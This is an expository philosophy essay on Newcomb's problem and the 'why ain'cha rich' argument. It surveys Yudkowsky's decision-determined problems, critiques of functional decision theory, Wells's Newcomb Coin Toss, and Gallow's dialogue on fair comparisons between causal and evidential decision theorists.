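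Parfit replies that what to do and what sort of person to be were always separate questions. Lewis had argued similarly about nuclear deterrence. He agreed that it could be rational to form the intention to retaliate, because the intention might prevent an attack, but denied that it would be rational to retaliate if the attack came anyway. Gauthier answered that you can't accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. Parfit thinks the policy works through the intention and doesn't require the acts, which are "merely the unwelcome side-effects".

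In the hitchhiker case, it is hard to separate the disposition to pay from the act of paying. The driver wants the $1,000 and values your intention only because he expects it to lead to payment. For Yudkowsky, too, a disposition is nothing beyond the act. By an agent's type he means the act she will actually perform, which excludes any resolution she might later drop. If you would refuse to pay once you reached town, then you are disposed to refuse, and the driver sees that in the desert. You can't decide to be a payer and put off deciding whether to pay. Parfit can accept this and still say that someone who has made himself a payer is better off for it, but pays irrationally.

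In *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, Chappell uses Parfit's argument against Yudkowsky's 2008 essay. In Chappell's version of the island story, Joe takes a pill that makes him ignore threats. His neighbor Tom, who always carries out his threats, then makes the mistake of threatening him with a bomb. Chappell also sides with Joyce about what Rachel envies.

One reader replied that Chappell's cases involve someone who rewards or punishes a way of thinking, while the theories of Yudkowsky's circle are meant for situations in which others respond only to what you would do. That is a fair reply to another of Chappell's examples, in which a demon scans your brain and tortures you if you are too rational. But it doesn't work for the bomb example. Tom leaves Joe alone because of what Joe would do if threatened, so this is the sort of situation these theories are meant for.

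A one-boxer has a better answer to the bomb. Joe dies only because Tom made a mistake, just as an unlucky one-boxer loses because the predictor made one. With the 90% predictor, one in ten people who take only the opaque box find it empty, but one-boxers don't think this makes their policy foolish. If lapses like Tom's are rare enough, people who ignore threats still do better on average than people who shine shoes on demand. Causal theorists find this answer chilling because Joe, unlike the unlucky one-boxer, knows about the mistake when he chooses.

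### What the hitchhiker adds

Yudkowsky chose the hitchhiker to answer a different complaint. Causal theorists can say that decisions exist to bring about good effects, and that a predictor who responds to them in advance is as arbitrary as a being who rewards people for thinking that the sky is green. The driver in Yudkowsky's version isn't arbitrary, because he is thoroughly selfish and wants $100 for a rescue that will cost him $20 in food and gas. He has no interest in rewarding irrationality, and he could just as well think of you as a black box that may or may not produce $100 when he takes it out of the desert. People often try to predict one another for similar reasons, and treat one another accordingly.

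The driver doesn't have to be especially perceptive. With Arbital's figures, being the sort of person who pays is worth more if the driver is right more than about 50.03% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks even the faintest blush makes CDT the wrong way to calculate, although he grants that a faint blush changes the numbers only slightly.

He also considers a defense for the causal theorist. If the driver judges by reputation, a causal agent will pay, because paying now causes people to trust her later. Another commenter on Chappell's post wanted to handle all such cases this way, by replacing one-off encounters with repeated games or games with observers. The defense covers much of ordinary life, but it doesn't cover a last promise that nobody will hear about, and Yudkowsky is asking about cases like that.

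The case is less helpful in showing that paying would be *rational*. Most people would pay the driver out of gratitude and because they had promised, but the story removes both motives. The same commenter said he was uneasy with the assumption that he wouldn't want to pay someone who had rescued him from the desert. If refusing seems wrong to us for that reason, our reaction is weak evidence about what a perfectly selfish person should do in town.

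Yudkowsky doesn't claim that wishing for a different decision rule always discredits the one you have. A powerful enough being could threaten anyone into choosing the first option in alphabetical order, and he says he would think poorly of an agent who refused to switch rules in such an emergency. So the wish counts against CDT only if Newcomb's problem, unlike the threat, is a fair test of how well an agent decides.

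## Fair problems: payoffs that depend only on the decision

Any decision theory will lose if someone powerful enough sets out to punish the people who follow it. Yudkowsky imagines a predictor that hates followers of a decision theory called Q. It examines an agent named Quenya before she chooses. If she follows Q, it leaves the opaque box empty, and if she follows any other theory, it puts a million dollars in. Followers of Q end up far poorer than everyone else, however sensible Q may be. Their choice can't change what is in the opaque box, so they take both boxes, as everyone else does.

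A predictor could treat followers of CDT, EDT, or a theory nobody has thought of yet in the same way. No agent could be rational, then, if "Rational agents should WIN" meant that a rational agent never does worse than anyone else. Yudkowsky therefore has to say which losses count against an agent. He calls a problem fair if doing worse than others on it would make him think less of an agent's rationality. This only labels what he is looking for, so he adds two conditions. The agent must do worse systematically, because buying a lottery ticket is a mistake even for someone who wins. The agent must also foresee the loss, because an unforeseen catastrophe is not a sign of bad judgment.

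These conditions aren't enough. In the gum case, a causal theorist who carries the gene and chews gum knows she is far more likely to die of an abscess than people who lack the gene and avoid gum, but chewing is still the right choice for her. To excuse her without also excusing the two-boxer, Yudkowsky looks at what the payoffs depend on.

### The Alphabetical Box

In his example of an unfair problem, a box labeled A holds $1,000 and a box labeled B holds $2,000. A superintelligence will kill your three-year-old daughter unless you choose by picking the label that comes first in the alphabet. It reads your thoughts, and if you take box A because you worked out that this would save your daughter, it kills her anyway.

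A human would probably be stuck, because we can't stop ourselves from thinking about consequences. An AI that can edit its own code could add an exception to its decision rule for the hour when it expects to face the boxes, and then choose alphabetically without calculating anything. In a gentler version, the predictor puts a million dollars in box A, which is opaque, only if it expects you to choose alphabetically.

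People who choose alphabetically reliably do better on this problem than people who maximize expected utility, and everyone can foresee this. Yudkowsky doesn't conclude that choosing alphabetically is rational. If box A paid the same to everyone who took it, an expected utility maximizer could work out that box A was best and do as well as anyone who chose alphabetically. She does worse only because the superintelligence pays people for how they choose, regardless of which box they take.

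### What the payoff may depend on

This suggests that a fair problem should give the same payoff to everyone who makes the same decision, however they reached it. Yudkowsky calls such a problem decision-determined. He also calls it algorithm-invariant, because the algorithm that produces a decision doesn't affect the payoff. The Alphabetical Box is algorithm-dependent, since its payoff does depend on the algorithm.

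Past results don't always show whether a problem passes the test. Suppose there are two genotypes, and only people of the first have taken vaccine B. Everyone who took vaccine A was sick for a week, and everyone who took vaccine B was sick for a month. The choice of vaccine seems to settle the outcome, but these results don't show how vaccine B would affect people of the second genotype.

| | Vaccine A | Vaccine B |
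|---|---|---|
| First genotype | Sick for a week | Sick for a month |
| Second genotype | Sick for a week | Sick for a day |

If everyone knows these facts, people of the second genotype are foolish to take vaccine A, even though they do exactly as well as people of the first genotype who sensibly take it.

Yudkowsky therefore defines the classes by a problem's mechanism, the steps for computing what each agent receives. A problem is decision-determined if no step refers to any property of the agent except her decision-type, which is the sort of choice she makes in some decision she faces in the problem, past or future. A problem is action-determined if no step refers to any property of the agent "except an action the agent has already actually taken." Both kinds of mechanism may use random numbers and facts about the outside world.

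In Newcomb's problem, the mechanism refers to the agent's decision-type twice. At seven o'clock the predictor fills the opaque box if she is the sort of person who will take only that box, and at eight o'clock her decision-type determines which boxes she takes. This is still true if the predictor errs at random 10% of the time. The step at seven refers to a choice she hasn't made yet, so the problem isn't action-determined.

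| Problem | What the payoff depends on, besides chance | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Two buttons that pay $1,000 and $10,000 | Which button you pressed | Action-determined and decision-determined |
| Newcomb's problem | What you take, and what you were going to take | Decision-determined only |
| Gum | Whether you chew, and your genes | Neither |
| Vaccines | Which vaccine you take, and your genes | Neither |
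| Alphabetical Box | Which box you take, and how you choose it | Neither, because it is algorithm-dependent |

Every action-determined problem is also decision-determined, since we can replace "what she did" with "what she does in that decision".

Newcomb's problem as Nozick first told it falls outside both classes, because his predictor penalizes people who decide by tossing a coin. Someone who takes only the opaque box after thinking about it finds a million dollars, but someone who makes the same choice because a coin landed heads finds nothing. Yudkowsky fixes this by assuming that you have no coin with you, or that the predictor can also predict how your coin will land.

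### Gloria

Yudkowsky defines Gloria, the ideal agent whom the causal agent Reena tried to imitate, for decision-determined problems that she fully understands. In such a problem, a given type of decision leads to the same payoff, or the same lottery over payoffs, for every agent. Gloria works out these payoffs and makes the type of decision with the highest expected value.

No agent can systematically do better than Gloria on a decision-determined problem. An agent's expected payoff depends only on their decision-type, and Gloria has the type with the highest expected payoff. A two-boxer can still leave with $1,001,000 if the predictor makes a mistake.

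This result is true by construction. The class is defined so that one list of payoffs applies to everyone, and Gloria is defined as the agent who picks the best item on the list. A causal agent is unbeatable on action-determined problems for the same reason. Yudkowsky himself states the general pattern. If payoffs depend on some feature X of the agent, she does best when the reasoning that determines X takes into account everything that depends on X. If X were her whole method of reasoning, we could define an agent who always has the best-paid method, and nobody would beat her at the Alphabetical Box. So the proof can't establish which features of ourselves we should take into account.

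The definitions don't guarantee that anyone meets such problems in real life. They also don't give a method, because Gloria already knows what each type of decision leads to, while a theory for real agents has to explain how to find out. Yudkowsky says he can call CDT reflectively inconsistent on these problems, meaning that its followers would wish for a different decision rule, but that he hasn't shown CDT to be irrational or Gloria to be more rational.

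Yudkowsky explains what he thinks causal agents do wrong with an example. Randy, a causal agent, can press a brown button that pays $1,000 or an orange button that pays $10,000 but cancels a $1,000,000 deposit due in his account two days later. If Randy knows about the cancellation but leaves it out of his thinking, he presses the orange button and loses the $1,000,000. Yudkowsky thinks a causal agent in Newcomb's problem makes a similar mistake, because he knows that the content of the opaque box depends on what sort of chooser he is but ignores this when he chooses. A causal theorist will agree about Randy but reject the comparison, because pressing the orange button stops the deposit, while taking both boxes doesn't empty the opaque one.

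Randy, watching Gloria leave $1,000 behind, may think she superstitiously believes that her hand can fill a box. She needn't believe this. Yudkowsky replies that she could be a short computer program that reads a description of the problem and looks for the best-paid type, with no beliefs about what her hand can do.

### Vanilla and one box

Gloria is not an evidential theorist, though both take one box in Newcomb's problem. They choose differently in Newcomb's Soda, where being randomly assigned a chocolate soda earns $1,000,000, choosing vanilla ice cream earns $1,000, and 90% of past ice cream choices matched the soda's flavor.

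| Choice | Average payoff of people seen to choose this way | Average payoff if everyone chose this way |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| Both boxes | $101,000 | $101,000 |
| Chocolate ice cream | $900,000 | $500,000 |
| Vanilla ice cream | $101,000 | $501,000 |

The figures for ice cream differ between the columns because the researchers hand out the sodas regardless of what anyone will choose. If everyone picked chocolate, half of them would still have drunk the vanilla soda. But the predictor responds to how people choose, so if everyone took one box, 90% of them would find the million.

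Gloria follows the right-hand column, so she takes one box and eats vanilla. A causal theorist also eats vanilla but takes both boxes, and an evidential theorist also takes one box but eats chocolate.

Yudkowsky tried both problems on four friends who hadn't heard of Newcomb's problem. One took both boxes and chose vanilla. The other three took one box and also chose vanilla, although one of them first said chocolate. Yudkowsky admits that four people are too few to prove much, but their answers make it less plausible that people who take one box must be following EDT without knowing it.

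The soda case also shows how much the winning criterion now differs from the taunt. The chocolate eaters in the trials are on average about $400,000 richer than Gloria can expect to be, and they can ask her why she isn't rich. She has to answer that they owe their money to the soda, not to their choice. Joyce's Rachel gives nearly the same answer about the psychologist's deposit. Gloria can use this answer only because she has a view about which payoffs depend on decisions.

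An evidential theorist needn't accept that view. *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?*, a blog post that defends the evidential answer, suggests that vanilla seems sensible only because the numbers in the story suit our intuitions about causes, and proposes changing them. Suppose that vanilla pays one cent, and that everyone who has ever picked chocolate turned out to be a millionaire and no one who picked vanilla did. Gloria still eats vanilla for the cent. Many people who would take vanilla for $1,000 will hesitate here.

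The hesitation may come from assuming that the record applies to you. If you know that you'll pick your flavor by reasoning about the payoffs, and that anyone who reasons as you do would pick the same one, you can learn little from your choice about which soda you drank. An evidential theorist who believed this would eat vanilla too. She and Gloria disagree only when she thinks the soda may be influencing her reasoning without her knowledge.

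### Which class is the fair one?

A causal theorist can say that only action-determined problems are fair, since no agent does better than hers on them. She can then call Newcomb's problem unfair because the predictor pays people for choices they haven't made yet. Yudkowsky grants that there is "a scent of justice" in holding an agent responsible only for what she has done. But he points out that a decision-determined mechanism uses no extra information about her, only the same choices, which she does make.

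Yudkowsky also argues that an agent loses nothing by handling the larger class of problems. Gloria does as well as a causal agent whenever payoffs depend on actions alone, and better when they also depend on dispositions. CDT also gives an answer to Newcomb's problem, which is to take both boxes, so he thinks we may judge it by the result.

However, this argument supports an even larger class of problems. An agent who could adopt whatever method of reasoning had the highest payoff would match Gloria on decision-determined problems and beat her at the Alphabetical Box. Yudkowsky's appeal to real life has the same difficulty. He says you may call a hypothetical problem unfair, but it's no use complaining that life is unfair when other people really do try to guess what you'll do. People also reward and punish each other for how they think. An employer may turn down an applicant who decides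 by calculation, even if she would make every choice he wanted.

So Yudkowsky needs a reason why fair payoffs may depend on an agent's decisions but not on its decision procedure. In *Functional Decision Theory*, he and Soares say that it is one thing to argue that agents have no say in their decision procedure and "quite another thing" to argue that they have no say in their actions. On this view, a test is fair if its payoffs depend on what agents control, and agents control their decisions.

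Real problems rarely fit the classes exactly. Yudkowsky says the hitchhiker's problem, in which a driver rescues only people who will pay him later, isn't strictly decision-determined, because some people blush more than others and some wrongly believe they'll pay. He calls such cases decision-contaminated. He also says Gloria can't handle this problem at all unless the driver is an ideal predictor.

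Even that exception fits his definition poorly, because the definition allows a mechanism to refer only to decisions that the agent definitely faces. A hitchhiker left in the desert never reaches the town and never has to decide whether to pay. The version of *Functional Decision Theory* that Schwarz refereed for a journal uses a broader definition, which counts a problem as fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her "actual and counterfactual behavior". The hitchhiker's problem is then fair, but the causal theorist has to accept responsibility for choices that she will never make.

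### Do you control what the predictor saw?

The defense of the decision-determined class depends on your decision-type being up to you in the way your actions are. Yudkowsky thinks this follows directly, since your type is just what you end up doing. A rabbi he once knew turned a corner at a red light by driving through a gas station, and said this was allowed as long as he meant to buy gas when he pulled in and then changed his mind. Yudkowsky assumes the predictor isn't fooled by such tricks.

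A causal theorist accepts that you control what you do at eight o'clock, but denies that you thereby control what the predictor did at seven. In *Why one-box?*, an online dialogue between a sympathetic one-boxer and a skeptic, the two-boxer takes much the same position as Joyce's Rachel, that one-boxers are the best type to be but two-boxing is the rational *decision*. The causal theorist treats choosing a type and choosing which boxes to take as separate choices, made at different times with different options. Schwarz adds that if you bind yourself in advance, your later self makes no decision and only carries out the earlier one.

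Gloria decides in front of the boxes, without binding herself beforehand. She thinks the predictor foresaw whatever she concludes there, so she treats the content of the box as going with her conclusion. If the predictor is perfect, it is hard to fault her, because her type and the prediction will never differ. If the predictor is fallible, she weights the prediction by its accuracy. The causal theorist doesn't deny that the content of the box and the conclusion go together, but she denies that this makes the content part of the choice. The definition of a decision-determined problem doesn't give the causal theorist a reason to change her mind.

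### Moving a problem from one class to another

Retelling a problem can also change its class. Yudkowsky says Newcomb's Soda has the same structure as the gum case. He calls vanilla "Gloria's decision", which puts the soda among the decision-determined problems, but he excludes the gum case because its background treats people with and without the gene differently. The only relevant difference is that a random draw picks your soda, while the gene is a property of you. If we start the gum story earlier, with a random draw that gives some people the gene, the gum case becomes decision-determined too, though nobody's chance of survival has changed.

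This does no harm, since Gloria chews the gum anyway. Treating a coin toss as a third option in Nozick's original problem matters more. With a perfect predictor, tossing pays $500 on average, because the opaque box is empty and half of the tossers also take the $1,000. The predictor now responds only to which of the three options you will take, so the problem is decision-determined after all.

The Alphabetical Box can also change class. It is algorithm-dependent for a human, who can't decide to stop thinking about consequences. But an AI that can rewrite itself can install the alphabetical rule before the superintelligence looks. Installing the rule is an action, so for that AI the problem is action-determined, and even a causal agent solves it. A problem's class therefore depends on which of their own features agents can choose, which is what one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about in Newcomb's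 problem.

The philosopher William MacAskill raises a harder case in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). Suppose Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and the predictor predicts from nationality alone. If 90% of Scots and 10% of the English take one box, and equal numbers of each play, she is right 90% of the time. One-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000, as in the usual story. But the payoff depends on nationality, as the gum payoff depends on a gene, so the problem isn't decision-determined. MacAskill thinks that functional decision theory would then tell you to take both boxes, and that this undermines its motivation, since the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

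Abram Demski, who defends a theory of the same family, suggested that Yudkowsky and Soares could accept two-boxing here. The concession seems less damaging if you know how the predictor makes its prediction. A Scot who knows that all Scots get the million has no reason to leave the $1,000 behind, and an evidential theorist would agree.

If you know only the predictor's record, you don't know which class of problem you are in. Suppose she either responds to your actual decision, with 90% accuracy, or goes by something your decision doesn't affect, such as nationality. By Gloria's way of counting, the stakes are the same as for Reena's resolution, so taking one box is better if the chance that the predictor responds to your decision is above one in 800. People who accept the winning criterion can therefore often choose without being sure which class of problem they face.

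MacAskill also argues that there is no sharp line between the two kinds of predictor. Suppose a physical process S in your brain makes you likely to take one box, and S by itself also causes money to be in the opaque box. This looks like the gum case. If instead an agent looks at S, sees that it will lead you to take one box, and puts the money there, the case looks like Newcomb's problem. MacAskill finds it arbitrary that this extra link in the chain should reverse the right choice, and he points out that we could gradually simplify the agent until it was barely an agent.

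Someone defending the classes could ignore the agent and ask whether the payoff would change if you decided differently while S stayed the same. It wouldn't in either story, so both are like the gum case. But this answer concedes most of the causal theorist's argument. Every predictor examines something about you, whether a brain scan, a copy of your code or your face, and if we hold that fixed, the payoff never depends on your decision. The one-boxer has to say that some of the things a predictor might examine, such as an exact model of your reasoning, can't stay the same while your decision changes. She then has to explain which things these are, and the 2010 definitions don't provide that explanation.

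### Is there a neutral measure of performance?

Schwarz doubts that two sides who disagree about which problems are fair could still agree on how to compare the theories' results. *Functional Decision Theory* says that FDT agents achieve more utility than CDT and EDT agents on fair problems, and Schwarz asks what it means for an outcome to depend only on an agent's behavior in the problem. If it means that her behavior is evidence of the outcome, EDT will often do better. If it means that the outcome would be different if she behaved differently, causal theorists will accept the definition but say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the box. Schwarz can just about see a reading that favors the new theory on many problems, but he thinks it is "tailored to FDT".

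MacAskill makes a similar complaint, and reports that Yudkowsky and Soares admit in a footnote that they can't define the class of fair problems. He also thinks that they are answering a different question from their rivals. CDT and EDT are accounts of what makes an act right, like the rule in chess that checkmate wins the game. A theory that earns the most over a lifetime is more like a set of rules of thumb for playing well, such as not bringing your queen out too early, and the best set depends on the world you live in. For example, if people burned the followers of functional decision theory at the stake, nobody should want their children to adopt it.

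Yudkowsky and Soares had themselves appealed to a parent's hopes, saying it would be strange if the correct theory of rationality were one that loving parents would hide from their children. A commenter on Schwarz's post defended them by saying that *no* decision theory can protect its followers from people who punish them for using it, so this is hardly a point against theirs. That is right, but Gibbard and Harper could have said the same in defense of CDT.

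Demski offers a more exact standard. He says that a decision problem should come with a definite procedure for putting agents into it, which he calls its construction. You then judge a way of deciding by its expected payoff over the whole construction, using the probabilities that hold before anything has happened. In Newcomb's problem the construction includes the prediction, so one-boxers do better.

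MacAskill objects that earlier probabilities are a poor guide to what you should do now. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, then tasted both and found that you prefer hummus. Avocado has the higher expected value by your earlier probabilities, but you should obviously eat hummus. Demski replies that we should compare policies, which are complete plans for every situation that might arise. If you had thought it 70% likely that you would prefer avocado, always eating avocado would give you your favorite 70% of the time, while eating whichever you turn out to prefer would give it to you every time. So his standard lets you learn from what you taste. Even so, a causal theorist can ask why she should be bound by a calculation from before the prediction, when all she can choose now is which boxes to take.

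Oesterheld (2017), in *Decision Theory and the Irrelevance of Impossible Outcomes*, asks how anyone could settle a debate in which each side finds its own basic answer obvious. Comparing the theories in a simulated world would give some result, but someone has to decide which problems the simulation contains and whether to score the agents' choices or the agents themselves. A score based on expected value already favors one side, because the theories disagree about how to compute expected value.

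It may be better to look for cases in which a theory does badly by a standard its own followers accept. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021), by Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, describes a single choice in which an agent who follows CDT voluntarily loses money in expectation. The paper then extends this to a sequence of choices that amounts to a Dutch book, a set of deals that guarantees a loss to whoever accepts them. This result is more embarrassing for CDT than Newcomb's problem, where two-boxers still gain at least $1,000. Whether it is neutral depends on whether causal theorists must calculate the expected loss as Oesterheld and Conitzer do.

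Schwarz's own test is which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however the agents came to face them. He thinks selfish causal agents generally do better on this test, though he says he can't prove it is the right one. It compares people who face the same boxes with the same contents, so it never compares a one-boxer who has a million dollars in front of her with a two-boxer who has an empty box.

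## Fair comparisons: did the two agents have the same options?

Schwarz's test makes more precise a point causal theorists have made since Gibbard and Harper, that you can judge who chooses well by who gets rich only if the people you compare had the same chance of getting rich. Wells claims to have found a problem that gives causal and evidential theorists equal chances, and in it the evidential theorists end up poorer.

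### When riches are evidence

Wells imagines Eva, who follows EDT, and Casey, who follows CDT, playing Newcomb's problem once a month for years. Each time, both believe they are playing only once, and they forget the game afterward. Eva ends up far richer, but Wells thinks the comparison is unfair for the same reason as in his story about eye color.

He accepts that comparing earnings can sometimes be informative. Suppose that each month a distributor tosses a fair coin and puts a $6,000 check in a box if it lands heads, or a $4,000 invoice if it lands tails. You can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Watson always takes it for free and gains $1,000 a month on average. Dudley always pays and loses $2,000 a month on average. Both have the same options and the same odds, so Dudley does worse only because of his own choices.

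Wells requires the agents' circumstances to be equal, and by circumstances he means what Lewis called dependency hypotheses (the causal hypotheses K in the formula for U). Watson and Dudley meet this standard because they face a check equally often, but Eva and Casey fail it because they don't face a full box equally often. The standard is exact, but it is a causal theorist's standard, so it will trouble evidential theorists only if they do badly in a problem they also consider fair.

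### Mary and the Red Sox

Frank Arntzenius (2008), in *No Regrets, or: Edith Piaf Revamps Decision Theory*, had already tried to use the taunt against EDT. In his example, Mary follows EDT and bets on a long series of baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox. She is convinced the Yankees will win 90% of them, and she must place one of two bets on each game.

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
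|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

A winning bet pays $2 on the Red Sox and $1 on the Yankees, and a losing bet costs $1 on the Red Sox and $2 on the Yankees. The Yankees win often enough that betting on them gains 70 cents a game on average, while betting on the Red Sox loses 70 cents. Before each bet, a perfect predictor of the games and of Mary's choices tells her whether she will win her bet. Either way, the Red Sox bet looks $1 better, so she always bets on the Red Sox and steadily loses money. A causal theorist who goes by the teams' chances of winning ignores the announcement, bets on the Yankees and makes a profit.

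Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, replied that the example is subtly incoherent, drawing on the philosopher Michael Dummett's work on whether we can make sense of effects that precede their causes. They also objected that Arntzenius averages over the wrong population of acts. Among people who have heard the same announcement, those who bet on the Red Sox always end up a dollar ahead of those who bet on the Yankees. Before the announcement, Mary expects the Yankees bet to do better, and at that point EDT recommends it. Arntzenius's argument depends on combining the advice EDT gives her after the announcement with the expectations she had before it.

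Wells agrees that the argument fails, and adds that it doesn't favor causal theorists either. Arntzenius assumes, in a footnote, that his causal theorist has no opinion about which bet she will make. Suppose she does have one, and the predictor tells her she will lose. If she expects to bet on the Yankees, she should expect the Red Sox to win, so she would rather bet on them. If she expects to bet on the Red Sox, she should want to bet on the Yankees instead. Either way, she would pay a small fee to silence the predictor, just as Mary would.

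### A coin toss with a light

Wells's own problem, Newcomb Coin Toss, starts from the fair coin and the box that Watson and Dudley faced. After the coin toss determines what is in the box, a predictor foresees whether you will buy the box or take it for free. If the box holds the check and the predictor expects you to take it for free, it turns a light on. If the box holds the invoice and the predictor expects you to buy, it turns the light off. In the other two cases, it tosses a coin to decide whether the light is on or off. You may look at the light before you choose, or you may pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

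With a perfect predictor, the average results for people who look are as follows.

| | Light on | Light off | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the box for $3,000 | $3,000 | −$3,667 | −$2,000 |
| Take it for free | $2,667 | −$4,000 | $1,000 |

For buyers, the light is on only when the box holds the check, so a buyer who sees it on is sure of a $3,000 profit. For people who take the box for free, the light is on for every check but also for half of the invoices. Whether the light is on or off, buyers do $333 better on average than the others who see the same thing. Yet overall they do $3,000 worse, because the light is on only a quarter of the time for buyers and three quarters of the time for the others. The averages reverse in the same way as in the table of chewing gum and the gene, except that here the evidential theorist finds out which column she is in before she chooses.

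So if Eva looks, she will buy the box whatever she sees. (With a 99% accurate predictor, buying is still ahead by about $200 in each column.) Before looking, she would much rather take the box for free, but she can foresee that she will buy it if she looks. She can then expect to lose $2,000. If she pays the fee, she won't be tempted to buy and can expect to lose only $1,000, so she pays. Casey reasons that paying $3,000 for a box can't improve its contents, so she has no reason to pay to avoid the light. She keeps her $2,000, takes the box for free whatever the light shows, and gains $1,000 on average.

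The coin gives Eva and Casey the check equally often. Eva envies nothing about Casey except her decisions, which makes Eva a better example for Yudkowsky's principle than Joyce's Rachel. Wells rejects EDT and gives causal theorists a taunt of their own, "when it's fair, why ya poor?" Wells's argument doesn't conflict with Lewis's proof that nobody can foreseeably reward V-irrationality, since no choice in Wells's problem attracts a rich reward in advance.

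### What Eva can say for herself

Wells grants that Eva would lose nothing if she could commit herself at the start to keeping the $2,000 and then taking the box for free. If she could write her decisions on a card and have a proxy carry them out while she watched from a soundproof glass cell, she would do as well as Casey. An evidential theorist might therefore say that Eva ends up poorer because she can't commit herself in advance. Wells answers that Casey can't do so either and still does better, so this shared inability can't explain the difference.

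This is a good answer, but one-boxers have given it for years. In Newcomb's problem, Eva gets rich without binding herself, while Casey gets rich only if she can bind herself before the prediction. A causal theorist who presses the point against Eva has to claim that Newcomb's problem is unfair and this one isn't.

Arif Ahmed's reply to Wells, *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb’s Problem and Elsewhere* (2020), denies that Wells has described any decision problem in which followers of EDT do worse on equal terms. Ahmed finds four possible problems in the story and argues that evidential theorists do at least as well as causal theorists in all of them. He also offers a case in which causal theorists have the same opportunities and end up worse off. Weatherson's *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?* (2024) summarizes the central complaint, which is that Eva and Casey have different evidence when they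 decide about the fee, because Eva knows that she will follow EDT when she comes to the box and Casey knows that she will follow CDT.

At the start, Eva chooses between losing $1,000 and losing $2,000, while Casey chooses between losing $1,000 and gaining $1,000. Each takes her better option. If they then face the box, Casey has seen the light and Eva hasn't, so their evidence differs. Nobody with Eva's evidence and prospects does better than she does at any point.

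Weatherson thinks the complaint also counts against the original taunt. In Newcomb's problem, the causal theorist believes she faces an empty box and the evidential theorist believes hers is full. If different expectations about one's own choices make a comparison unfair, this comparison is unfair too. An evidential theorist could reply that Eva and Casey might begin with the same beliefs and differ only once they decide. But Casey knows which theory she follows, so she expects an empty box before she deliberates. Ahmed's defense of Eva therefore seems to prevent him from using the taunt, at least when the agents know which theory they follow.

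Even if Eva makes no mistake at any single step, she is paying $2,000 not to see a light. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that it is always rational to look at free evidence before you decide, and EDT breaks this rule. The sum is much larger in another of Wells's games, where you may look into Newcomb's opaque box before choosing. If Eva looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, and the predictor will probably have foreseen that. With a 90% predictor, she would pay up to $799,000 not to look. Wells doesn't use this game against her, because even after paying she ends up richer on average than Casey.

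### Four proposals over coffee

Wells assumes that we know how to equalize two people's opportunities. Gallow tests this assumption in his dialogue between Erica, who one-boxes, and Chloe, who two-boxes. Erica thinks two people face the same choice if they have the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. If they face it over and over, their average takings will approach what they expected, and the one who expects less is irrational. She says Fred's greater winnings don't show that she was irrational, because he had different evidence. Fred could see $1,000,000 in an open box and left the $1,000 beside it, while Erica could see that her open box was empty.

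Chloe wants to compare people only when they have the same opportunities. She first proposes that a choice is irrational if, in the long run you would face by making it, the other choice would have paid more. By this standard, one-boxing is irrational, because two-boxing would have paid $1,000 more in a one-boxer's long run as well as in a two-boxer's.

Erica answers with a game of two doors, one black and one white. A predictor who is right 80% of the time has put $100 behind whichever door it expected you *not* to take. Whichever door you choose, you will average $20, and the other would have averaged $80. Under Chloe's rule, both choices are therefore irrational. The philosopher William Harper was willing to accept that such a game has no rational choice, but Chloe isn't.

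Chloe noticed that she kept changing her mind in front of the doors until she was equally inclined toward each. She next proposes to judge strategies, which may give each door some probability, by how they would do in the long run if the money were placed as it is for someone in this kind of equilibrium. The money is then behind each door half the time, so every strategy seems to average $50 and a fifty-fifty strategy passes her test. Erica points out that the fifty-fifty strategy actually averages $20, because the predictor can foresee how Chloe's mental dice will land. If the money is behind black half the time and the predictor is 80% reliable, Chloe must be choosing black half the time. Asking how some other strategy would do with the money in those places means imagining a player whom the predictor can't predict as well.

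This is awkward for two-boxers generally, since the same is true of the boxes. When Chloe says that a one-boxer would average $100,000 over the long run with the boxes a two-boxer gets, she is imagining a one-boxer whose choice the predictor gets wrong nine times out of ten.

Chloe tries accepting that if rivals have to be unpredictable in her long run, she must count herself as unpredictable too. With two options, this gives the same verdicts as a version of CDT that Brian Skyrms developed and Joyce endorsed, in which you keep revising your beliefs about what you will do until neither option looks better.

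Erica replies with an example involving two envelopes. Envelope Y always holds $20. Envelope X holds $100 if the predictor, who is right 90% of the time, expected you to take Y, and otherwise nothing. Chloe's equilibrium is to take X seven times out of eight. At that rate she expects to find $100 in X 20% of the time, so the envelopes look equally good to her. But X pays her only $10 on average, because it tends to be empty when she takes it, and overall she averages $11.25. Erica takes Y every time and gets $20 each time. Chloe can't say that she did as well as anyone could have with the series of envelopes she faced, because always taking Y would have got her $20 each time too.

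### Wealth created and wealth received

Chloe then stops looking for a single long run in which to compare everyone. Instead, she considers each person in their own long run and asks how much they squandered through their choices. The amount squandered is what the other choice would have paid on average in the same circumstances, minus what the person's actual choice paid.

| Choice | Average received | What the other choice would have paid | Squandered |
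|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $900,000 | $901,000 | $1,000 |
| Both boxes | $101,000 | $100,000 | −$1,000 |
| Either door | $20 | $80 | $60 |
| Envelope X | $10 | $20 | $10 |
| Envelope Y | $20 | $90 | $70 |

On Chloe's final proposal, a choice is irrational if the other one squanders less. Both doors are now permissible, because nobody can avoid squandering $60. One-boxing is irrational because it needlessly gives up $1,000. This is what Chloe means by saying that rationality goes with creating wealth, not with having it. A large inheritance doesn't show that the heir invests well.

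Erica suggests measuring what a choice earns by how much your fortune changes when you make it, which would credit her with $1,000,000. Chloe points to a version like Joyce's, in which the money is already in the bank. Refusing the $1,000 there leaves Erica's fortune unchanged, so her measure would credit her with nothing, even though she agrees that it is the same game. Chloe therefore compares the fortune you have with the fortune you would have had.

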